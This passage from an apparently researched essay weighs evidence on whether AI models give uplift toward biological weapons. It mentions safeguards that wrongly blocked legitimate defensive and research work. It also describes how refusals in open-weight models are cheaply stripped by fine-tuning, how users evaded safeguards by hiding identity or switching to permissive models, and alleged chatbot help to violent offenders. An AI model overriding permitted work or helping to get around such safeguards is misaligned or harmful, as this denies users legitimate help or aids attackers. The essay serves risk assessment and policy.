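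These figures are too high for most novices, because repeated attempts are rarely independent. A person who doesn't know why an experiment failed will probably make the same mistake again. Most participants in the 2025 trial failed the harder tasks despite unlimited attempts. Attackers working in secret also can't retry freely, because each attempt takes time and materials and may attract attention. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the threat of an inspection or police activity has been enough to make covert programmes stop work or move their equipment.

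Diagnosing failures is especially valuable when an attacker can retry an experiment. According to Hindustan Times, knowing why one delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next is an essential skill that a textbook alone can't teach. If a model could reliably identify the cause of a failure, each attempt would improve on the last, and the overall gain could be much larger than the gain on any single attempt.

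The most worrying argument against relying on attackers' lack of skill is that a novice might do the physical work while a model supplied much of the judgment. SecureBio estimates that a person needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures, but only weeks to learn the physical skills, with which models help least. Models already outscore virologists on written questions about troubleshooting. However, the novice would still need the skill to notice and report the details that an exam question supplies.

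### What outsourcing and automation might change

An attacker who lacks a skill might pay someone else to do the work or automate it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, argued that outsourcing and laboratory automation could weaken barriers that seemed more important than knowledge at the time. Vogel mentions a similar concern about cloud laboratories, automated facilities that run experiments for remote customers.

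So far, automation works best for routine jobs. Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, observes that the leading providers concentrate on the assays (standard tests) that make most sense to automate at scale. Setting up a machine takes a lot of preparation, which is worthwhile for a test that a laboratory will run thousands of times but usually not for one it will run once. This suggests that automation will first replace the skills that people can already learn fairly quickly, and that unusual work will stay manual for longer.

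A machine also follows its instructions whether or not they make sense, so someone still has to choose the method and interpret unexpected results. George Mason University (2024) summarises Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that new tools create problems that require new expertise to solve. A capable model could supply some of that expertise. This is why the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, sees the risk in the combination of models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing, each of which would remove a different obstacle.

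Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, reports no public evidence of an AI agent conducting unsupervised laboratory experiments to create a dangerous biological agent. A secret attempt might leave none, but the lack of any known case is a reason to treat automated production as a future risk.

Attackers could outsource part of the work without a robot if they found a willing contractor. They wouldn't need the manual skill for that part, but they would have to specify the order correctly and convince the contractor that it was legitimate. Splitting a project between suppliers could also create technical problems, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes covert programmes struggling to combine equipment and materials from incompatible sources. If contractors and automated laboratories take over more of the manual work, their checks on customers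 will have to provide some of the protection that attackers' lack of skill provides now.

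## What changes when anyone can download and fine-tune the model?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check its customers, much as a contractor or an automated laboratory can, but nobody can check someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine. There is strong evidence that people can cheaply remove the built-in refusals from a downloaded model, but much less about how far the altered model helps someone cause harm, partly because the largest trials with novices mainly used closed models.

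### What the developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, lists five ways open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, and users can alter them more freely and run them on their own machines. The developer can't withdraw them and usually can't see what people do with them.

Misuse is harder to catch when a developer can't see how people use its model. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, this was discovered partly because Anthropic runs the model itself. The company banned and reported the accounts it found misusing its models, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. With a downloaded model, there would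 have been no account to ban, and the requests might never have left the user's computer.

Some people use open-weight models through a commercial host, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts to monitor use. This might catch careless users, but only on hosts that cooperate.

A developer also can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. It can stop official downloads, but people can still pass on the copies they have. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who accepted a licence, and the weights leaked soon afterwards, in March 2023. A closed model's weights could spread in the same way if someone stole them.

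Closed models aren't secure either. People trick them into answering, and some companies let customers fine-tune them, which can also weaken their refusals. But a fix to a closed model reaches every user, whereas anyone who prefers the old version of an open-weight model can keep using it.

### Two reasons to fine-tune

Someone might fine-tune a model to stop it refusing requests, or to teach it more about a subject such as virology. These two kinds of fine-tuning have very different costs and results.

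Removing a model's refusals gives the user access to knowledge already in the model. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, estimate that renting the computers needed to train Llama-2-70B, which Meta released that year, would have cost an individual $3 million to $6 million. Another developer made a version without refusals for about $200. Only one person has to pay that, because others can download the altered version. Altered copies of a smaller Llama 2 model appeared within two days of its release.

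Newer models have the same weakness. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, says her team tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost".

Adding specialist knowledge seems to achieve less. Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 training the altered Llama 2 further on virology papers, which did not appreciably improve its accuracy or abilities. One likely reason is that a fine-tuned model still answers from memory, whereas a model with a search tool can consult the papers.

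Fine-tuning a model on papers probably adds little to the literature synthesis it can already do by searching them. Fine-tuning could add more by teaching a skill, such as working out why an experiment failed. But this requires many good examples, and the people best able to write and check them are already specialists. So specialist training would mostly suit an organised group with its own experts, while removing refusals could help almost anyone.

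### The 2023 hackathon

Gopal and colleagues studied what would happen if someone removed the safeguards from a capable model. They recruited 17 people from the Boston area, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, none of whom specialised in virology. Participants had one to three hours to find out whether someone could obtain the 1918 influenza virus for use as a weapon. The researchers chose this virus because they thought it had only about a 5% chance of spreading if released, since many people now have some immunity to it.

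Each participant queried two versions of Llama-2-70B, one with Meta's safeguards and an altered one with additional training on virology papers. Participants could also search the web for papers the models suggested.

The researchers told participants to state their harmful purpose openly, which no real attacker would do. They reasoned that a future model with perfect safeguards would refuse every dangerous request, and that existing models already refused the most blatant ones. Blatant requests to the ordinary Llama 2 could therefore simulate requests to a perfectly protected future model. Making the same requests to the altered version would show how much of that protection remained after someone fine-tuned the model to remove it.

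Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely. The ordinary model almost always refused them, while the altered model nearly always tried to help, sometimes after a comment about ethics. All but one of the participants found the altered model much more helpful.

Gopal and colleagues compared the conversations with a private checklist of the information someone would need. Nobody got enough for a complete plan, although one person came very close. Several learned that the project would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. When participants missed something on the checklist, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves and found that it could supply the missing information. They said it could guide a user through the easiest route in half an hour if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. The participants often couldn't, and lost a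 lot of time to invented facts and references.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to protect them from theft, should be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set size, whoever causes it. Developers would have to carry insurance, which would cost more for riskier models. Insurers would have a financial reason to demand good safety tests.

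### Why the hackathon couldn't measure uplift

The hackathon had no comparison group. Nobody attempted the task with only a search engine, a textbook or a biologist willing to answer questions, so the results can't show whether the altered model gave any uplift. A participant who found a useful paper after a model suggested search terms might have found it just as quickly without the model. The half-hour demonstration is also weak evidence of uplift, because someone who could spot all the model's mistakes might not have needed the model.

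Gopal and colleagues reply in the paper that models make the information easier to get, and that they never claimed it was "otherwise unattainable". They argue that models explain difficult subjects and spare the user a search through many pages, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, makes a similar argument in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He sees a stark difference between getting a synthesised answer to a typed question and "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces oneself.

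This is a good answer to people who think public information can't be dangerous, but a comparison is still needed. If a model makes information easier to get, people who use it should find more in an hour than people who don't, and a control group would have tested that. OpenAI's trial a few months later had a control group, and GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2, didn't save its users time. That makes it doubtful that Llama 2 gave much uplift, although GPT-4 still refused some of the participants' requests.

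The paper also mixes a claim about existing models with a claim about future ones. It shows convincingly that people can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are published, and this will remain true of better models unless someone invents safeguards that survive fine-tuning. But the researchers could have shown this by asking the altered model a few questions themselves. By recruiting participants and recording how close the participants came to the goal, they seemed to be testing whether Llama 2 was already dangerous. They write that existing models had "arguably" not reached the point where open release does more harm than good. The warning is therefore mainly a forecast, and how persuasive it is depends on how capable one expects later models to be.

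### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues think people disagree about open models partly because their studies answer different parts of the question. They divide the question into six steps, which together should show a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology, including closed models. They apply these steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse, including the hackathon paper.

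| Step | Question | Their assessment of the hackathon paper |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what, and with which resources? | Clear: untrained individuals obtaining a pandemic pathogen |
| Existing risk | How likely is this without open models? | Missing |
| Existing defences | What already prevents it? | Partial: covers immunity and scarce skills, but not controls on materials |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | Missing: no comparison with the internet or with closed models that people trick or fine-tune |
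| New defences | How easily could society adapt? | Missing: proposes liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions could change the answer? | Missing |

The last assessment is a little harsh. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge Llama 2's weaknesses and report that training it on virology papers didn't help. But beyond citing the general pace of progress, they give little support for their certainty that future models will be dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues judged six of the seven studies incomplete. An incomplete study can't show by itself that open models increase the risk, but they stress that it isn't necessarily flawed.

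The framework doesn't automatically favour open models. Kapoor and colleagues used it to examine fake sexual images of real people and found that open models added considerable risk. People had already used them to make vast numbers of such images, with identifiable victims. For biological weapons, the fourth step is still the weakest, because the largest trials with novices have mainly tested closed models.

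The fourth step also depends heavily on what the open-weight model is compared with. Compared with an internet search, an open-weight model without refusals should give about as much uplift as an equally capable closed model without safeguards. Compared with closed models as the public uses them, it adds only the help that their safeguards would have blocked. Weak safeguards on closed models could therefore make an open-weight model appear to add almost no risk.

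Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework covers only known kinds of misuse and has no method for weighing a model's risks against its benefits, so it can't determine whether a model should be released.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers had usually reported how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests. That rate is weak evidence of how a model will behave after people change it.

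The researchers considered an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it on expert biology material and taught it to use a web browser. They tried a similar approach for cybersecurity.

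OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of its own o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High", its threshold for meaningful help to novices. If the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it probably fell short too.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. It still fell below the expert baseline at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though some of its training targeted that weakness. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the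 biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the fine-tuned model's improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser. On one test of long answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of 20%. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning hardly improved the model because the original hadn't refused and browsing was of little use. This supports the view that searching the literature matters more than training the model on it.

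The study makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open-weight models than it was, because the researchers did not give those models the same training and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. It also understates what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, because the training data were fairly small and the tools simple. Wallace and colleagues suggest that restoring documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might help an attacker more than their own training did.

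Most of the tests used harmless questions as substitutes, and no novice worked with the altered model, so the study didn't measure uplift in people. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because the study contributed to its decision to release the model. But the study tested a much more demanding case than measurements of refusal rates do, and SecureBio's tests provided some outside evidence. The study supports the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what was available in August 2025.

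### Tests of newer open-weight models

That conclusion doesn't extend to later models, many of which are stronger. Guerra and her RAND colleagues tested open-weight models and found them "quite comparable" in capability to frontier models. This is more worrying than OpenAI's result because it applies to stronger models and comes from researchers who don't sell models. But there could still be a meaningful gap between models described as "comparable".

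Some developers have published their own assessments. In November 2026, Reflection AI used automated tests to compare Beam with 12 other open-weight models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran each test three times, with every model at its highest reasoning setting. It concluded that Beam would have only a "Limited" effect on the risk from biological weapons, and said outside evaluations supported this. Like Reflection AI's trial with novices, these tests compared Beam only with other open-weight models.

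Meta took a different approach with a programming model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes public tests, as well as private ones on dual-use skills and on tasks closely related to making harmful agents. Meta judged that open release was unlikely to add to the risk of a biological catastrophe.

These reports are useful but hard to compare because each developer chose its own tests and comparison models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that even a good comparison at release can't determine how much harm will follow, since people may later fine-tune the model. A developer could reduce this problem by testing an altered version before release, as OpenAI did, but it can't anticipate every improvement others will make.

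### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch counted back to the last date when the world's leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one, the average lag was six months.

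The gap between open-weight and closed models averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This was slightly wider than an earlier estimate for 2023 to October 2025, which put the lag at three months. The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise them more for public ones, and developers of closed models don't always release their best models.

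People who worry about open weights infer that any dangerous ability in today's closed models will soon appear in one that anyone can download. If so, the safeguards on a new closed model keep its abilities from malicious users for only several months. OpenAI's reassurance about gpt-oss is already out of date because open-weight models have improved. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss scored 140.8 and o3 147.3, but by April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had scored 151.6.

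Kimi K2.6 also scores above Gemini 2.5 Pro (146.7) and Claude Opus 4 (143.4), which novices used alongside o3 in the written tests by Zhang and colleagues. The uplift measured in those tests is therefore probably a rough guide to how much a good open-weight model can now help a novice, although the estimates for Kimi K2.6 and o3 overlap.

But the index measures general ability, and the lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about 7 months for reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag for biology could be longer or shorter, though RAND's finding of comparable abilities suggests it isn't very long.

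How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on what developers choose to publish. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, offered Muse Spark only as an online service in April 2026, and has since published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing, the lag would grow. The trend of open-weight models catching up is a good reason for closed developers to warn others about a dangerous ability as soon as they find it, but it doesn't prove that everyone will eventually have that ability.

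### The case for open release

Open weights have benefits, including for safety. Kapoor and colleagues explain that a hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending private data to another company. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire them. Researchers can study how a model works internally and how its safeguards fail, which often requires the weights. Open models also make it less likely that a few companies will decide what everyone's AI may do. Some of these benefits are limited because some research, such as tracing how a model acquired a bias, may also need the training data.

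Safeguards on closed models can also obstruct defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. It used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign, and both sides have commercial interests.

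Many biologists would benefit from open models, but the argument that these models help defenders is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. A company can use a model to find a software flaw and fix it within days. A model might help scientists design a vaccine just as quickly, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it before it could help stop an outbreak.

### When is the added risk small?

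Supporters of open release often say that it adds little risk, which could mean that a single model adds little to those already available. That was a fair description of gpt-oss, but small additions accumulate. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen 3 scored 145.8 in July 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. No step was larger than 3.4 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but the total was 5.8 points in nine months. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this accumulation, and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds.

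The chance of an attack may remain low after open release, but a low chance can still matter when the harm is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open release raised the yearly chance of an attack that killed a million people from 0.1% to 0.12%. An attack would still be very unlikely, but the expected number of deaths would rise by 200 a year. The benefits of openness might outweigh this, or the true increase might be zero, but nobody has measured the benefits or the added risk well enough to say.

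A third argument is that refusing to publish a model achieves nothing if somebody else publishes a similar one. This is persuasive when an equally capable model is already available, but much weaker when one is only expected. Each developer could justify publishing a dangerous model by saying that others will, and once one did, the rest could correctly say that such a model was already available. Even if another developer publishes later, the delay gives researchers time to finish a trial and governments time to prepare.

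The evidence so far doesn't justify a general ban on open-weight models, since no controlled trial has shown that one gives people substantial uplift over an internet search. It also doesn't justify assuming that the next, more capable model will be safe. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* offers a sensible compromise, in which the amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive tests before release and an outside audit. The framework would place little burden on developers of a small model that repeats abilities people already have.

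Safeguards that survive fine-tuning would make the choice easier, but Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will ever achieve them.

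## Who would misuse a model, and how would they go about it?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals still needs a reason to cause harm and the ability to act on the model's answers. Researchers disagree about who is most likely to have both. Some fear that a very large number of novices will try, each with a tiny chance of success. Others think trained people would benefit first and account for more of the danger. Sceptics expect most attackers to choose guns and simple bombs over biological weapons, and to learn from a textbook or an experienced colleague as readily as from a model.

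### Many novices or a few trained people?

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for worrying about novices. It says that biological terrorism is rare mostly because it is technically difficult, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If AI provided the means, poorly resourced attackers would account for most of the risk. But attacks may also be rare because hardly anyone wants to make such a weapon.

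People worried about amateur biologists long before chatbots existed. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, quotes warnings from 2003 and 2008 that people would soon do advanced biology in their garages, and lists the danger from hobbyists among the field's "myths". In the 2025 laboratory trial, most novices failed the harder tasks even in a well-equipped laboratory, which suggests that those warnings were premature.

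Trained people are a concern because they can already judge a model's answers and do much of the physical work, so a model may only need to fill one or two gaps. Chan and colleagues expect experts in neighbouring fields to use models to get knowledge they lack, and specialists in the relevant field to gain speed and help with troubleshooting more than new abilities. They also single out insiders, who already work in a suitable laboratory and can bypass the checks that would stop an outsider. Safeguards on a model do less to stop insiders, because getting a model's help was never their main obstacle.

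A model that can guide a novice through a whole project can presumably also help a trained person with the one part they find difficult, and may have been able to do so for some time. If so, a developer who waits for a trial to show uplift in novices will get the warning late. But specialists won't necessarily benefit first. A model that explains the basics well but makes mistakes on advanced questions would help novices more than specialists, who already know the basics.

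### Counting expected successes

Whether novices or trained people matter more depends on how many of them try and how much the model changes their chances:

added successes = number of people who try × (chance with the model − chance without it).

Here is a comparison with invented numbers.

| | Novices | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Number who try | 10,000 | 100 |
| Chance without the model | 0.001% | 1% |
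| Chance with the model | 0.004% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes without the model | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected successes with the model | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Added by the model | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The model quadruples each novice's chance and raises each trained person's by only half, yet it adds more expected successes among the trained people.

Small changes to the inputs reverse the result. With 20,000 novices instead of 10,000, the model would add 0.6 successes among them. The model might also persuade more people to try. If it drew in another 10,000 novices, the expected number of successful novices would rise from 0.1 to 0.8, an increase of 0.7. The comparison also treats every success as equally harmful, although a trained person might be able to cause far more harm than a novice.

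### Sandberg and Nelson's chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked the same question in *Who Should We Fear More*, before chatbots were part of the debate. They modelled an attack as a chain of steps from intent to a biological event, and gave each actor a level of "power", meaning roughly skill and resources. They assumed that there are many weak actors and very few powerful ones, following a power law, and that the chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve.

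*Who Should We Fear More* finds that a powerful actor is the most likely perpetrator of an attack, even though weak actors are far more numerous. Weak actors have a small disadvantage at each step of an attack, and these disadvantages multiply. When an attack takes fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

A simplified version with only two kinds of actor shows how. Suppose there are 100,000 weak actors who each have a 10% chance of passing any step, and 100 powerful actors who each have a 90% chance. If everyone tries, the expected successes are:

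| Steps in the chain | Weak actors | Powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 59 |
| 4 | 10 | 66 |
| 3 | 100 | 73 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 81 |

A model that could reliably complete a step for its user would in effect remove that step. Removing two of the five steps would increase successes by about a quarter for the powerful actors and a hundredfold for the weak ones. There is therefore more reason for concern about novices if models can take over whole steps than if they only improve the odds a little.

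Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. If weak actors had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing one step in a chain of three, their expected successes would fall from 100 to 0.1.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that nobody can calculate from a new organism's design how it would spread in the outside world, and that finding out is tens of thousands or even millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He concludes that only a deliberate, well-resourced programme could create a new agent capable of global catastrophe, and that AI would not remove the difficulty.

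Montague says Sandberg and Nelson concluded that hobbyists and disgruntled students pose most of the danger, but in their abstract they draw a similar conclusion only for short chains. Montague's own conclusion concerns only new agents that spread widely, so it gives little reassurance about known pathogens or smaller attacks. He also estimates the difficulty from theory because there are no data.

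### Inputs that nobody knows

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) replaced invented numbers with estimates drawn from case studies, comparable events, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. The report covers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus to start an epidemic. It compares the present with a future in which AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make such a virus and helps them plan an attack.

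The last row of this table is the product of Righetti's estimates, excluding the chance that the authorities intervene. Arrows show the change from the baseline to the future with AI.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
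| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected capable people who try each year | 0.009 → 0.018 | 0.006 → 0.132 | 0.002 → 0.040 |

At the baseline, the PhDs account for about half of the total, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI, they account for about a tenth, and the STEM graduates for more than two-thirds. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different models, because trained people matter most while the help is modest, but people with a general scientific education matter more if the help becomes large.

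The 10-point gain is a hypothetical threshold that Righetti chose, and nobody has measured a gain that large. The 2025 laboratory trial suggests that models from that year provided a smaller gain, at least for novices given eight weeks.

Righetti estimates that crossing the threshold would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack from 0.15% to 1.0%, if nobody took new precautions. The 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after. Six subject experts and five superforecasters gave similar medians, 0.1% and 0.6%, but they were reviewing Righetti's analysis, so their agreement is not independent support.

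The weakest inputs are about intent. No survey can establish whether 0.03 or 0.3 in a million capable graduates would try to make a virus this year, and a tenfold error in that rate would change the group's contribution tenfold. Nobody knows whether easier tools would tempt more people, or whether those most willing to cause mass death are also less likely to have the patience for years of training. Trials that measure how much a model helps willing participants can't show how many people outside the trial are willing.

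### Why choose biology, or a chatbot?

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni asks why a disturbed loner would attempt a biological weapon when he could buy a rifle. He grants that a model without safeguards could help with the middle of the process, but thinks obtaining the right pathogen and spreading it would remain large obstacles. He also doubts that states need a model to find new agents, since the ones they already know would work well enough.

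Past behaviour mostly supports him. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the Islamic State used crude chlorine devices dozens of times, and in attacks by its predecessor in Iraq, the explosions killed people, not the gas. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* observes that terrorist groups usually adopt technology that is already on sale, widespread or proven by others. They are therefore unlikely to pioneer new biological weapons but likely to use chatbots, which are already widespread.

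Attackers who want a biological weapon might get more help from sources other than a language model. In RAND's planning study, the team with the best plan earned its biology score mainly by reading papers, and the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial found YouTube more useful than any model. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of past weapons programmes suggests that a serious group would gain most by recruiting an experienced scientist.

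If attackers avoid biology partly because it is difficult, a model that made it easier could change some of their minds. The fear is also about rare exceptions, such as Aum Shinrikyo, rather than most violent people. But multiplying the number of violent people by a model's uplift would overestimate the danger, because most of them would never attempt a biological attack.

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson, who co-wrote the 2020 risk-chain paper, draw a different lesson from attackers' preference for simpler means. They argue that AI safety work focuses too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states, organised groups, chemical weapons and improvised explosives. Chemical weapons and explosives involve different technical steps, so a test about viruses is a poor guide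 to whether a model would help with either. They also suggest that someone who asks about explosives today may be rehearsing for something worse, but they give no example.

### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the best public evidence about real users. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. All five involved working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

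| Subject of the research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry | Helped to edit later research documents | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing | Restricted the researcher to weaker models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour | Did not intervene |
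| Venom toxins as a source of new drugs | Helped to build a database and design software | Mostly did not intervene |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Helped with research and progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

Much of this help was literature synthesis or ordinary office work. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, partly to use its knowledge of published papers in planning and interpreting experiments. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mainly clerical, because the models involved were among its weakest. In the third case, a much stronger model, Opus 5, proposed the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistical plan. This must have saved the applicant a lot of time, but much work remains between a grant application and a finished experiment, and Anthropic could not compare the result with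 what the scientist would have written alone.

Every case was dual-use. The smallpox-related project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the trait it studied. The venom project had an explicit medical goal. The chikungunya project worried Anthropic more because it was to take place at a military research institute, even though the applicants appeared to be civilians.

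Some users hid their identity or location. One service supplied models to dozens of life scientists and used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Its operator returned within days of being banned.

Many safety tests don't reflect how a capable malicious actor would behave. In the 2023 hackathon, for example, participants stated a harmful purpose openly and questioned versions of a single model. Anthropic argues that actors who state their malice openly are often unsophisticated, and that a more capable one would make each request look like normal research. Such a person could also use several models and keep the best answer from each. A developer that tests only its own model may therefore underestimate what its users can achieve with several.

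Safeguards still made a difference in the bird flu case, because the researcher had to work with weaker models. If the most permissive models are also less capable, a refusal leaves the user with worse help even when another model will answer. This effect shrinks as open-weight models improve, since people can easily stop those models from refusing.

Secrecy is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so even a scientist with harmless aims would have to hide their location to use it there. Researchers may also want to avoid refusals because these can block legitimate work, as Mahato found. In the fifth case, the scientist asked Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and of viral proteins vague in progress reports. This is more suspicious, but scientists sometimes hide unpublished work from competitors too.

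### Whom a developer can see

A developer can record only the misuse it detects among its own users. Anthropic's records leave out other companies' customers and anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer. They might also leave out a novice with a paid account who asked only innocent-looking questions.

How a company searches also affects whom it finds. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search focused on institutions will mostly find professional scientists. Anthropic also chose the five published cases because they were notable, so we can't use them to tell whether novices or experts misuse models more often.

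Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people interpret the cases, since it competes with the developers of the more permissive models and concludes that developers should offer advanced biological abilities only to verified users. But it interprets the cases cautiously in its report, as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern want to use American models for dual-use work, and not as evidence of an imminent threat. The cases support part of the argument about trained people, that they seek help from models and get some, but don't show that any of these researchers is an attacker.

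### Violent offenders who consulted chatbots

Criminal cases provide evidence about people who intended harm, or whom the police accuse of it. Nearly all public cases involve conventional violence. Breaking Defense (2026) reports in an opinion article that police described the January 2025 Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. It also reports that a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026.

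Two Florida cases left more detailed records. According to AP's *What to know about how a suspect in the killing of 2* (2026), a man charged with murdering two University of South Florida doctoral students had asked ChatGPT about guns and disposing of a body in the days before they disappeared. At one point, the chatbot replied that his question sounded dangerous. In the other case, prosecutors believe ChatGPT advised the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University on which weapon to use and on when and where he would find the most people.

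Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting. Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026) quotes the company's reply that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". OpenAI said it had identified an account it believed was the suspect's and given the information to the police.

To show that the model made a difference in these cases, investigators would need evidence that the offender learned something that changed the plan, or would have given up without the answer. A chat log records what someone asked and what the model replied, but not what they already knew or would have found with a search engine. For instance, the accused gunman was a student at Florida State and could probably have worked out for himself when the campus was busy. But a direct answer might have made him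 more confident, and a refusal might have slowed him down.

KNST's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports a man's allegation that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife detailed help with a plot to poison him. A claim in a lawsuit isn't a finding, and even proof that an offender consulted a chatbot wouldn't show uplift. So many people now use chatbots for everyday questions that some offenders would consult one even if it didn't help them.

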